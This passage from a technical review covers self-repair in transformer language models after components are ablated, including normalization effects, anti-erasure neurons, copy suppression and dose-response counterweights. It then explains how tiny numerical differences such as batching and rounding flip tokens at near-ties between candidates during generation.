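$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the direct effect changes by −0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is $0.02\times 15 = 0.30$ and the second is $1.02\times(-0.5) = -0.51$, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. By this formula, the repair is 0.29, although no head or MLP has behaved differently.

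The ratio exceeds 1 when the ablation shortens the residual stream, which happens easily if the head writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing an output of length 5 from a state of length 100 shortens the state by 1.9% if the cosine between them is 0.4, but by only about 0.1% if the output is perpendicular to everything else in the state.

Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head contributed most. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with one from unrelated text, on 99% when they replaced it with the head's average output, and on all of them when they set it to zero. Zero ablation was the most likely of the three to produce this kind of repair.

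They estimate that normalization restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on such tokens, averaged over many layers. This is a share of the direct effect, not of the total repair. They capped each token's share between 0 and 100% because the raw ratios were too extreme to average, and setting negative shares to zero pushes the average up. An average of 30% could mean that normalization restores 30% on a typical token, or everything on 30% of tokens and nothing on the rest.

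Normalization rescales every logit, so it can restore much of the correct token's logit without restoring much of its lead over other tokens. In the example, suppose the second-ranked token has a logit of 14 and the head has no direct effect on it. Rescaling raises that logit to 14.28, while the correct token ends at 14.79. The lead falls from 1.0 to 0.51, compared with 0.50 without rescaling. Normalization therefore recovers 58% of the lost logit but only 2% of the lost lead. It restores more of the lead over unlikely tokens, about 0.2 for a token that was 10 logits behind.

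Normalization also doesn't explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small. When Gong and colleagues held the normalization factors at their values from the intact model, the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance, while the increase in other heads mostly disappeared.

### Anti-erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to individual MLP neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 logit to a token and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, leaving a net contribution of 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1 and the formula gives a repair of 0.7. McGrath and colleagues call the subtraction erasure, and Rushing and Nanda call its disappearance anti-erasure. The neuron acts as a counterweight to the head, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) also finds counterweights among the heads involved in indirect object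 identification.

A few neurons often account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the final MLP layer, which has 11,008 neurons. On over 40% of the tokens where the head contributed most, the most helpful neuron alone compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. In Pythia-160M, the most helpful neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation.

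These results exaggerate how concentrated the repair is, because the researchers picked the most helpful neurons separately for each token. Among thousands of neurons, some will change in the helpful direction by chance. They estimated that about 40% of the final layer's neurons changed noticeably and that many of the changes canceled out. The top few neurons' contributions can therefore add up to more than the whole layer's net repair. The helpful neurons also varied with the text, and in Pythia-160M no single neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

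### Compensation in larger models

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on model size. The researchers returned to indirect object identification and ablated the heads that retrieve the right name in six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. Larger models have more of these heads, so ablating a fixed number would make the comparison unfair. The researchers instead adjusted each ablation to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution, then measured the score on 2,000 new sentences.

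| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in score | Share repaired | Normalization's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 15% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | 6% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 4% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 7% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 1% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 6% |

The last two columns are percentages of the direct contribution removed. A negative fall means that the score rose.

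The three smaller models recovered slightly more than the whole loss, while the three larger ones recovered between a third and a half of it. Normalization contributed little in all six, as its formula predicts for a score of about 4 logits. The score is a difference between two logits, and normalization restores little of a small difference.

Most of the change occurs abruptly between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The study covers one training run per size, so some of the jump could be due to chance differences between runs, but a second model family shows a similar trend. When Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of the retrieval heads to 4 bits instead of ablating the heads, the share of the loss that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, and from 41% in OPT at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion.

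The rounding experiments also show that later layers can compensate for a component that is altered rather than removed. Deliberately coarse rounding of ten heads in Pythia-410M reduced their direct contribution by 1.70 logits but lowered the score by only 0.54.

Later heads in the larger models still respond to a removal, even though net repair is weak. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, Gupta and colleagues selected the heads that had responded most helpfully and held their outputs at the values they had before the removal. The drop in the score grew from 0.48 to 1.32, well above the 0.89 originally removed, so the damage would have grown downstream without those heads' response. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the same intervention lowered the score by another 0.30 logits, although the direct contributions of all the remaining heads, apart from those that suppress copied names, had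 risen by only 0.07 in total. Gupta and colleagues suggest that helpful and harmful changes partly cancel in the larger models, but they have not tested this.

There is no standard repair rate for a model of a given size. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model restored about 70% of what was lost, compared with 32% in a Pythia model of nearly the same size. But the Chinchilla experiment ablated whole layers, used factual prompts and measured the logit of one token, whereas the Pythia experiment ablated selected heads and measured the difference between the logits of two names.

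Results from GPT-2 small may also be cleaner than those from most models. Gong and colleagues ablated four groups of heads in GPT-2 small and tested whether their ranking predicts which heads compensate. The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests but averaged only 0.12. They then used the ranking in eight other models to complete partial circuits for induction, the copying of sequences that appeared earlier in the text. The heads they chose this way worked better than random ones in all eight models, but better than the next-strongest induction heads in only five.

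### Deleting and swapping whole layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted entire layers, attention and MLP together, one at a time from GPT-2 and Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In a second experiment, they swapped two neighboring layers. When the affected layers were away from the ends of the network, the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. Swapping did less damage than deleting, which means many layers can still be useful when they run one position early or late.

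The first layer was the main exception. Deleting or swapping it made the model spread its probability over many tokens. Lad and colleagues argue that this layer in effect finishes converting tokens into vectors, so every later layer depends on it. Swapping the last two layers was similarly destructive in Pythia, but GPT-2 largely kept its predictions. GPT-2 was more robust overall, possibly because it was trained with dropout, or because each of its layers has fewer parameters, so deleting one removes less.

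These experiments show that a model can work without a layer, but not that later layers compensate for its absence. Deleting a layer directly removes only that layer's update, because the residual stream still carries the outputs of earlier layers forward. If the update would have shifted each of the top two logits by 0.2 and they are 1 apart, the prediction stays the same even if no later layer responds. Detecting compensation requires comparing the layer's direct effect on the logits with how much they actually change when it is deleted, as McGrath and colleagues did.

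Removing a component can also have little effect because the next layer would have undone part of its update anyway. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found this partial reversal between neighboring layers during ordinary runs of Llama 3 and four other model families, but not in GPT-2 or Phi.

Newer models show the same contrast between the ends and the middle, with different boundaries. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) skipped or repeated blocks of layers in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Accuracy collapsed when a block included layers from both sides of layer 6. Skipping layers past layer 25 had little effect on accuracy. Running layers 18 to 22 twice improved accuracy on a set of exam questions, so this model tolerates some large changes to its middle layers that were not part of its training.

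How redundant a layer appears also depends on the test. *No Free Swap* (2026) compares two tests, one that replaces a layer with another and one that swaps the two. The tests gave similar results for Llama and Mistral models, but they can disagree, so the paper recommends running both on any model before removing layers from it.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the MLP in a layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether the selected experts act as backups for one another in OLMoE, which has 16 layers and uses 8 of 64 experts per token. At one layer and one token position, they removed the selected experts one after another, starting with those the router had given the most weight.

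In the tested layers from the first to the tenth, removing seven of the eight experts raised the average prediction loss by less than 0.083. An increase of 0.083 corresponds to multiplying the probability of the correct token by about 0.92. In the last layer, removing two experts raised the loss by 0.155, and removing seven raised it by 0.431, a factor of about 0.65 in probability.

Later layers could have repaired losses in the early layers, but not those in the last. The early interventions were also much smaller. Removing one expert moved the residual stream by 0.0041 on average in the first layer and by 0.1697 in the last, about 41 times as far. These are absolute distances, and states usually grow with depth, so the relative difference is probably smaller. Engmann and colleagues found a comparable rise in Qwen1.5-MoE, but there the experts with the most weight did not become more important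 in the last layer, so the size of the displacement does not determine the damage on its own. Without measurements of how later layers responded, we cannot tell from this experiment how much of the tolerance to early removals comes from repair.

Removing experts for every token can give the opposite pattern. *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026) switched off experts in a 40-layer model and found that the first 30 layers were fragile and the last 10 much more tolerant. The two studies used different models and different interventions. Engmann and colleagues disturbed a single position, so attention in later layers could still read intact information from all the others. Removing an expert throughout the text disturbs the earlier positions as well, and errors in early layers have more layers in which to spread.

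A model can also do without some whole expert layers. *LLM Compression by Block Removal with Constrained Binary Optimization* (2026) removed two or three of them from a 52-layer model that also contains attention layers and Mamba2 layers, an alternative to attention. The model kept strong benchmark scores for some choices of layers, but the effect depended on the task. Results on AIME25, a mathematics competition, were more sensitive to the removal than results on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

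## Why compensation happens: repair on demand or opposition already present

A later component that contributes more to the answer after an ablation may be a backup that did little while the ablated component was working. Or it may have opposed the ablated component's contribution all along, and has less to oppose once that component is removed. A network might contain such components because later layers refine a running estimate of the answer, or because training leaves several components able to do the same job.

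| Explanation | In the intact model | As the earlier signal weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Spare components | They contribute little | Nothing happens at first, then support for the answer appears |
| Standing opposition | Some components lower the logit of the current prediction | Their opposition shrinks in proportion |
| Iterative refinement | Each layer corrects part of the error in the current guess | Later layers push harder toward the answer |
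| Redundancy from training | Several components can do the same job | Others take over, more so after training methods that reward this |

### Copy suppression

The clearest case of standing opposition is attention head 10.7 in GPT-2 small (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero). In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that this head lowers the logit of a token the model is already predicting if that token occurs earlier in the text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. This prediction shapes the head's query, so the head attends back to "love" in the text and lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

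Both steps are visible in the weights. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, a query that encodes a predicted token matches that token's key better than any other key. For 84.70%, attending to the token puts it among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowers most. McDougall and colleagues also removed everything the head does except copy suppression and ran the model on ordinary web text. The resulting KL divergence was 23.1% of the divergence from ablating the head's entire direct effect, so they credit copy suppression with the other 76.9%.

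If an ablation removes the components that predict a copied token, head 10.7 has nothing to suppress. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers on the task of completing a sentence with the right name, then added up the changes in every later head's direct contribution. Head 10.7 and the similar head 11.10 accounted for 39% of the total.

Backup heads supplied much of the rest by a different mechanism. When the name movers copy a name, the suppressing heads attend to that name more and lower its logit. Backup heads raise the logit of a name they attend to, but they attend to this one less when the name movers copy it. Ablating the name movers reverses both shifts in attention, and both reversals raise the correct name's logit.

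The suppressing heads and the backup heads also seem to respond to different signals. Gupta and colleagues tested this in Pythia models by removing the name-retrieving heads' output from the input of selected later heads, while every other component still received it. The suppressing heads suppressed less, as expected. The backup heads' contribution hardly changed or fell slightly, although it rose after a full ablation. The backup heads must therefore respond to some wider change in the computation, not just to the missing input from the ablated heads.

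How much of the repair comes from copy suppression varies greatly between models. The table splits up the response to the ablations that removed about 0.8 logits from each Pythia model:

| Pythia model | Weaker copy suppression | Other attention heads | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 |
| 1B | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 |
| 1.4B | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 2.8B | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
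| 6.9B | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 12B | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Weaker copy suppression accounted for most of the repair in the smallest model and none in the next two. In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from weaker copy suppression and 0.51 from all other heads and MLPs. These other components are not necessarily backups, because they include any that opposed the answer without meeting the criteria for copy suppression.

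### Weakening a signal by degrees

An ablation compares a later component's contribution before and after removing an earlier signal. A backup component that switches on can produce the same two values as a component that was already opposing the signal and gradually opposes it less. *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, by Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, distinguishes these cases by weakening the earlier signal in steps.

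The researchers studied Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The prompts ask whether a statement is true or false, and each true statement is paired with a false one that differs only in the claimed fact. The researchers kept only the pairs in which a model judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model. They then measured how far the logits of the right verdict exceeded those of the wrong one.

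The candidate components are units, found by searching the weights, whose output raises or lowers the logits of words such as "true" and "fake". Most are single MLP neurons. In each model, one or two neurons form what the paper calls the core. Replacing the core's activations with those from the twin statement cuts the margin by 53% to 57%.

The dose $\lambda$ sets how much of the core's signal remains. If a core neuron has activation $a(x)$ on a statement and $a(x')$ on its twin, then

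$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta, \qquad m = \frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x')-a(x).$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its normal activation. A dose of 0 puts it at the midpoint, where it carries no information about the verdict, and a dose of −1 gives it the activation of the opposite class. For a neuron with activation 6 on a true statement and 2 on the twin, these doses set the activation on the true statement to 6, 4 and 2. Zero ablation would be a dose of −2 here, which pushes the activation past the twin's.

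A second intervention, nested inside the first, measures what a later unit $r$ contributes at a given dose. With the core held at that dose, the researchers replace the unit's activation with its activation on the twin statement, where the core is at the same dose relative to the twin. The unit's contribution is the margin lost:

$$E_r(\lambda) = D(\lambda) - D(\lambda,\ r\ \text{swapped}).$$

The value is positive if the unit supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. Both margins come from a model with the same disturbed core, so the core's direct effect cancels. Unlike a direct contribution, this measure includes the unit's effects through later components.

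Ahmad and colleagues found that the contribution changes with the dose roughly along a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

The intercept $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what the unit contributes when the core carries no information about the verdict. The slope $\gamma_r$ is how much that contribution changes per unit of dose. Each unit has one slope but separate intercepts for true and false statements. The paper calls a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. Of the 81 units downstream of a core, 68 have slopes that differ reliably from zero, 52 of them negative and 16 positive.

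One counterweight is a neuron in Mistral's last layer that raises the logits of words like "false". On true statements, its fitted line is $E = -0.404 - 0.399\lambda$:

| Dose | Contribution on the line | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −0.80 | −0.77 |
| −1 (opposite class) | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| −3 | 0.79 | 1.09 |
| −5 | 1.59 | 1.49 |
| −7 | 2.39 | 1.44 |

In the intact model, the neuron lowers the margin by about 0.8 logits. At a dose of 0, the fitted line gives −0.40, so removing the core's signal would recover 0.4 logits without any spare component switching on. At −1, the opposition is gone. The fit covers only doses from +1 to −1. Beyond that range, the neuron first responds more strongly than the line predicts and then levels off.

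### What the lines show

The researchers used doses of +1, 0 and −1 to set the lines, then measured the contributions at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines' predictions missed by a median of 9% of each unit's range and explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A spare that stayed idle until the signal fell below some level would have given a flat stretch followed by a rise.

Both new doses lie between the fitted ones, so the test supports a gradual response over a sharp switch, but it doesn't support a straight line over other smooth curves. A quadratic curve through the same three doses had about a sixth of the affine line's squared error. The count of 68 units is even weaker evidence of a straight-line response, because the researchers tested only whether each slope differed from zero. For one of the 68, a line with a single intercept explains only 7% of the variation.

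A unit with a negative slope can still support the answer, because its contribution in the intact model is $\mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r$, which can be positive. One attention direction in Mistral, with an intercept of 0.302 and a slope of −0.083, supports the verdict by 0.22 logits when the core is intact and by 0.39 when the core carries the opposite signal. The paper counts it as a counterweight, but it behaves like a backup that is already active in the intact model.

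Another Mistral unit, a neuron in layer 24, has an intercept of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093. It contributes 0.002 in the intact model, about 0.10 at a dose of 0 and 0.19 at −1. An ordinary ablation would make it look like a backup switching on, but its contribution rises gradually as soon as the dose drops below the intact level. A component like the backups that Gong and colleagues studied therefore need not have a threshold. The lines support the idea that these units are already sensitive to the core's signal in the intact model, whichever way they push the answer.

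The distinction matters most in GPT-2 small, where Ahmad and colleagues used two name movers as the core. Ten heads of the known circuit lie in later layers, and seven of them have reliably negative slopes and roughly straight responses. Head 10.7 has the steepest slope, −0.886, which is seven times the next steepest. Two of the other three heads hardly respond. The third is head 11.10, the other suppressor, whose response is curved. When the researchers controlled head 10.7 along with the core, a straight line explained 97% of the variation in head 11.10's response, up from 41%. McDougall and colleagues had already found that the two suppressors interact, because head 11.10 has less to suppress when head 10.7 has already suppressed a token.

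The paper concludes that all seven heads are counterweights, but only head 10.7 is a known suppressor. Of the others, one is itself a name mover and five are backup name movers. Gong and colleagues' measurements show that the five backups together supported the right name even before any ablation. These heads oppose the core only in the sense that they contribute less when its signal is stronger.

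The weights provide some independent evidence that the sensitivity exists before any intervention. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the direction a core neuron writes to matches the directions a later unit reads from, compared with 2,000 random units in the same layer. Units with a closer match tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 across the four models. The match does not predict the slope's sign or exact size. It also predicts the size of a unit's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts steepness, so it may not be specific to compensation.

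### How far the conclusion reaches

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general is a response already present before ablation, and that ablation only reveals it. Their evidence comes from one true-or-false task, measured at a single answer token, and from ten heads in one name-completion circuit. It does not cover longer answers or multi-step tasks.

The researchers chose units by vocabulary before measuring them, which prevented them from picking those that happened to respond. This also restricted the search to units that write directly toward words about truth. The search could easily miss a component that compensates by redirecting attention or by rebuilding an intermediate feature for later layers. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays therefore describes only the selected units, not the whole network.

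The dose range is also a limitation, because ordinary ablations often fall outside it. Mean ablation of one of the GPT-2 name movers would deliver a dose beyond ±1 for 40% of prompt pairs.

They also acknowledge that their results do not rule out a true spare, a component that is insensitive in the intact model and responds only after an ablation. One attention direction in Llama comes close to this pattern. On false statements it contributes nothing measurable at −1 or −3, then 0.01 at −5 and 0.03 at −7. The effect is tiny and the doses are far more extreme than anything in ordinary text, but a fit between +1 and −1 would miss a component like this.

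### Two figures for normalization

The paper finds that rescaling by normalization could explain at most 4.5% of the compensation it audits, measured as the change in one later neuron's contribution. Rushing and Nanda find that when a single head is removed, rescaling restores about 30% of the head's direct effect on the correct token's logit. The two percentages are not directly comparable because they are shares of different quantities.

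If rescaling were the only thing that changed, a neuron's contribution would go from $E^0$ to $gE^0$, where $g$ is the final normalization factor of the intact run divided by that of the disturbed run. Normalization's share of the observed change $R$ is therefore

$$\frac{(g-1)E^0}{R}.$$

For a Qwen neuron with an intact contribution of −2.86, $g$ was 0.890 at a dose of −7. Rescaling alone would have raised the contribution by 0.31, which is 4.5% of the actual rise of 6.94. At doses between −1 and +1, rescaling's share never exceeded 0.6%. Rescaling also cannot turn opposition into support, because $g$ is always positive.

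How much a rescaling matters depends on the measure. A 2% rescaling can restore more than half of a removed head's direct effect, because it scales the whole logit, but it changes a neuron's contribution of −0.5 by only 0.01.

The interventions also differ. Deleting a head's output usually shortens the residual stream, whereas Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's signal with its opposite, which can lengthen it. At a dose of −7, Qwen's final stream was 12% longer on true statements, so normalization shrank every contribution. The audit covers one neuron in each of three models, with 50 statement pairs per model, and the researchers say its results do not carry over to deletion. The 4.5% figure is therefore not a reason to revise the earlier estimate.

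### Refining a guess

Iterative inference offers a reason why a network would contain so many negative slopes. On this view, each layer treats the residual stream as a draft of the answer and improves it. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, developed the idea for residual networks in general. If a block adds an update $f(h)$ to a state $h$, the loss changes to first order by

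$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(h)\cdot f(h),$$

so training that lowers the loss encourages updates that point against the gradient. In their experiments, the first few layers mostly built new features and higher layers mostly refined them.

A language model cannot follow this gradient exactly at inference, because the gradient depends on the correct next token. A layer could still compare the signal so far, $g$, with its own estimate $t$ of the right level and add $c(t-g)$, where $c$ is a positive constant. Its contribution would then fall linearly as $g$ rises. The layer would oppose a signal that is too strong and support one that is too weak, so the same mechanism would look like a counterweight in one case and a backup in the other. The Mistral neuron behaves somewhat like this. It opposes the verdict while the model is confident, has almost no effect at −1, where the margin has more than halved,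 and supports the original verdict at −3, where the model's answer has flipped. A linear response is therefore not enough to distinguish standing opposition from iterative refinement.

Rushing and Nanda looked for other signs of refinement. They multiplied a head's output by three and added it to the residual stream that the head reads. One head in GPT-2 Medium contributed less, as if it were adjusting for output already present in its input. Other heads contributed more. In the name task, the backup heads began to copy names when they received the residual stream that the name movers normally read, which suggests that both kinds of head respond to the same cue.

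Rushing and Nanda's informal impression, however, is that nothing compensates for induction heads or for heads that attend to the previous token. Refinement would explain this if later layers can redo some tasks but not others. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of transformers for tabular data, treats iterative inference and specialized circuits as compatible and cites self-repair as support for iterative inference.

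### Why training produces it

McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout and without randomly skipping whole layers, so compensation requires neither. Ordinary training never removes a component, so it cannot directly reward surviving a removal. Compensation must therefore be a by-product of something that helps the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues found the same counterweights in the pretrained versions of their four models, so instruction tuning is not the source.

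McDougall and colleagues suggest several ways in which copy suppression could help an intact model. Words that have appeared once tend to appear again, so early heads may learn to copy too readily, and later heads could learn to correct them. Suppression may also prevent overconfidence, and head 10.7 does make GPT-2 less overconfident. Finally, suppression could counter a built-in tendency to predict the current token again in models that use the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the output. But Pythia models, which use separate matrices and were trained without dropout, still contain a weaker form of copy suppression.

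Gupta and colleagues checked whether the models correct overly strong predictions by converting the residual stream after each layer into logits. In the four smaller Pythia models, the right name's lead over the other name peaked in the middle of the network and then fell, while in the two largest it peaked at the output. Copy suppression was also weaker in the largest model, at 0.2 logits compared with about 1.1 in the smallest. The researchers suggest that smaller models overshoot and use suppression to correct the excess, which would leave more suppression to release when an ablation removes the signal.

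Training checkpoints from four models fit this account, since overshoot and suppression broadly rose and fell together. But the researchers did not intervene during training, so they could not show that one causes the other. The overshoot also depends on the comparison, and disappears from the averages when they compare the right name with all other tokens instead of with the other name.

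## How a small internal difference reaches later tokens

A perturbation that survives to the last layer doesn't always change the text. The perturbed and unperturbed runs can produce the same tokens for a long time, until two candidates for the next token are nearly tied and the perturbation changes which one is selected.

### A hidden phase and a jump

Jaca and colleagues compared such pairs of runs in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They displaced the prompt's token vectors, generated text with greedy decoding, and measured the cosine distance between the runs' last-layer states. In about 90% of the pairs, both runs first produced identical tokens while the distance stayed small or shrank. Then one token differed, and the distance rose quickly until it leveled off. The displacements were 0.00035 or 0.0004 long, near the limit of the model's 16-bit arithmetic. Rounding may therefore have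 caused part of the difference, as it did in the chaotic regime that Islam and colleagues found for very small disturbances within a single pass.

*MarginGate* measured the effect of the rounding differences that batching causes. In five models, the last layer's cached keys and values stayed at a roughly constant distance from those of a reference run until the first changed token. At least for these rounding differences, this counts against Jaca and colleagues' suggestion that the disturbance accumulates until it is large enough to change a token. The median slope for the keys was at most 0.007 per token. That limit is loose, because such a slope would add 0.7 over 100 tokens and the typical distance before the change was only 0.37 to 1.37, but there was no sign of exponential growth. At the first changed token, the distance jumped to 12 to 82 times its earlier level, but by then the caches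 held entries for different words.

A repair experiment gives stronger evidence. Wherever a token differed from the reference run, the researchers restored the reference cache entry for that position and left all earlier entries unchanged. Texts from four models then matched the reference to the end, with an average of 0.93 to 2.35 repairs per text. If small differences had been accumulating in the rest of the cache, repairing one position could not have kept the texts matching for long. The hidden phase therefore seems to end mainly because the text reaches a near-tie, rather than because the disturbance has grown.

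Attention carries the disturbance to later tokens. Jaca and colleagues tested this by letting each token attend only to the most recent $w$ tokens. With $w=1$, nothing can pass between positions, and the runs never diverged. The runs diverged almost at once with very small windows, never with medium-sized ones, and after a delay with large ones.

The researchers attribute the stable middle range to the disturbed prompt sliding out of the window before any token has changed. If the window applies separately in every layer, the disturbance can last longer than $w$ tokens, because each layer can pass it on by another $w-1$ positions. In a model with 28 layers and a window of 50, it could reach up to $28 \times 49 = 1{,}372$ tokens past the prompt. Beyond that, if no token has changed, the disturbance is gone and the two runs perform identical computations. Full attention has no such limit because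 every later token can attend to the disturbed prompt.

### When a shift changes a token

Let $g$ be the gap between the top two logits in the undisturbed run, and $\Delta$ the amount by which the disturbance changes that gap. The runner-up overtakes the top token when $g + \Delta < 0$. If no logit moves by more than $\varepsilon$, the gap can shrink by at most $2\varepsilon$, so the top token stays the same whenever $g > 2\varepsilon$. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) uses induction to extend this kind of guarantee to a whole text. If the gap has been large enough at every step so far, both runs start the next step from the same tokens.

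In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured how often rounding closes the gap between the two most likely tokens. They ran fixed texts through Qwen2.5-0.5B, first alone and then in batches of 32. Batching changed 62 of 32,640 next-token predictions (0.19%). All 62 had a gap below 0.05, although only 4.3% of the predictions had gaps that small. No prediction changed when they repeated the run without batching.

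For small noise, the chance of a flip depends on the size of the shift and on how common near-ties are. Let $\rho$ be the density of gaps near zero, so that a share $\rho x$ of all positions have a gap smaller than a small value $x$. Felicio derives a flip rate that amounts to

$$p \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta|,$$

where the half is there because only shifts toward the runner-up can change the token.

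*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured both quantities by running three models on three types of graphics processor (GPU). The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, but about 1% of positions had a gap below 0.1. $\rho$ was between 0.06 and 0.17. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, changing the GPU shifted the gap by a median of 0.063. Using that median as the average shift, with $\rho = 0.1$, the formula gives a flip rate of about 0.3%. *MarginGate* found rates between 0.3% and 1.3% for batching.

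Higher precision makes flips proportionally rarer. BF16 stores 7 bits of a number's fraction and FP16 stores 10, so neighboring FP16 numbers are eight times closer together. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty switched Qwen2.5-0.5B from BF16 to FP16, the typical shift fell by a factor of eight and changed predictions fell from 320 to 45. With 32-bit numbers (FP32), none changed. But no level of noise is low enough to rule out flips, because the gap between the top two tokens' scores will always be even smaller in a few cases.

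*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a flip. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap between their logits had changed by about 0.125, which is the distance between neighboring BF16 numbers in the range from 16 to 32. For logits of that size, a single rounding step can change which word is most likely. Cooper and colleagues also found a median gap of 0.125 at the first token on which two GPUs disagreed.

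One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, fits this account less well. In about 10% of its flips, the replacement token was outside the top 50 candidates, whereas in the Llama and Qwen instruction-tuned models that *MarginGate* covers, it was always among the top three. A small shift between nearly tied logits cannot produce a replacement from outside the top 50, and *MarginGate* doesn't identify the cause.

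### The odds over a long text

If each token has the same independent chance $p$ of flipping, the chance that two runs differ somewhere in the first $L$ tokens is

$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

If a disturbance has a $p = 0.2\%$ chance of changing each token choice, the chance that it has changed at least one is 18% after 100 tokens, 63% after 500 and 98% after 2,000. It will therefore change most long texts.

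The share of texts that change rises with length roughly as it would if each token had the same chance of flipping. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) tests speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by letting the model check several proposed tokens in one pass, and so changes the order of the arithmetic. When the model checked four tokens at a time, 32% of 150 texts had changed by token 64 and 60% by token 128. A constant flip rate that gives 32% by token 64 would give 54% by token 128, and the gap between 54% and 60% is within the study's margin of error.

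Cooper and colleagues compared the formula with their own data, using each model's measured gaps and shifts to estimate $p$. The typical prediction was 1.5 times the measured share of changed texts. Clustering of near-ties could explain at least part of the excess. If half of all texts have a flip rate of 0.4% per token and the other half have no near-ties, the average rate is still 0.2%, but only 43% of the texts would change within 500 tokens.

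The formula also suggests that widening the gaps should keep more texts from diverging. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested this by fine-tuning a model with a penalty for small gaps between its top two logits. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the share of texts that changed with batching fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. The training lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The remaining flips occurred at the same typical gap as before, so the penalty had made near-ties less common without making the model less sensitive to them.

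A flip rate depends on the whole setup, not just the model. In one test with Qwen2.5-0.5B, batching changed the gap at more than half of the positions in texts of 256 tokens but at none in texts of 512, because at 512 the software happened to add numbers in the same order with and without batching. Someone who tested only the longer texts would conclude that batching has no effect.

### Why Lyapunov exponents fit text poorly

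In a chaotic system, the distance between two nearby states grows on average as

$$d(t) \approx d_0\,e^{\lambda t},$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. With $\lambda = 0.1$ per token, a difference of 0.0001 would reach 1 after about 92 tokens.

Jaca and colleagues fitted this curve to their runs, but the match was usually poor. The distance is flat or falling before the first changed token, jumps when the token changes, and soon reaches a ceiling. A fitted growth rate therefore mostly reflects how long the runs took to reach a near-tie. If the distance jumps from 0.0001 to 0.5 at a near-tie at token 100, the average growth rate up to that point is 0.085 per token. If the near-tie comes at token 200 instead, the rate is half as large, even if the network responds to the disturbance in the same way.

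The definition is also awkward to apply to text because it refers to infinitely small disturbances. Unless two logits are exactly tied, a small enough disturbance leaves a greedily decoded text of any given length unchanged.

Jaca and colleagues therefore prefer the first-divergence time. They also measured distances between sentence embeddings, which are vectors that each summarize a whole sentence. These distances rose more smoothly, but they attribute this to averaging over many tokens, so the smooth rise is not evidence of exponential growth in the network.

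They interpret the jumps as the form chaos takes in a system with discrete outputs. But a disturbance that never grows would produce the same jump when it reached a near-tie between candidate tokens. The runs show that the text is sensitive to tiny changes, but this doesn't establish chaos.

### Feeding back a vector instead of a token

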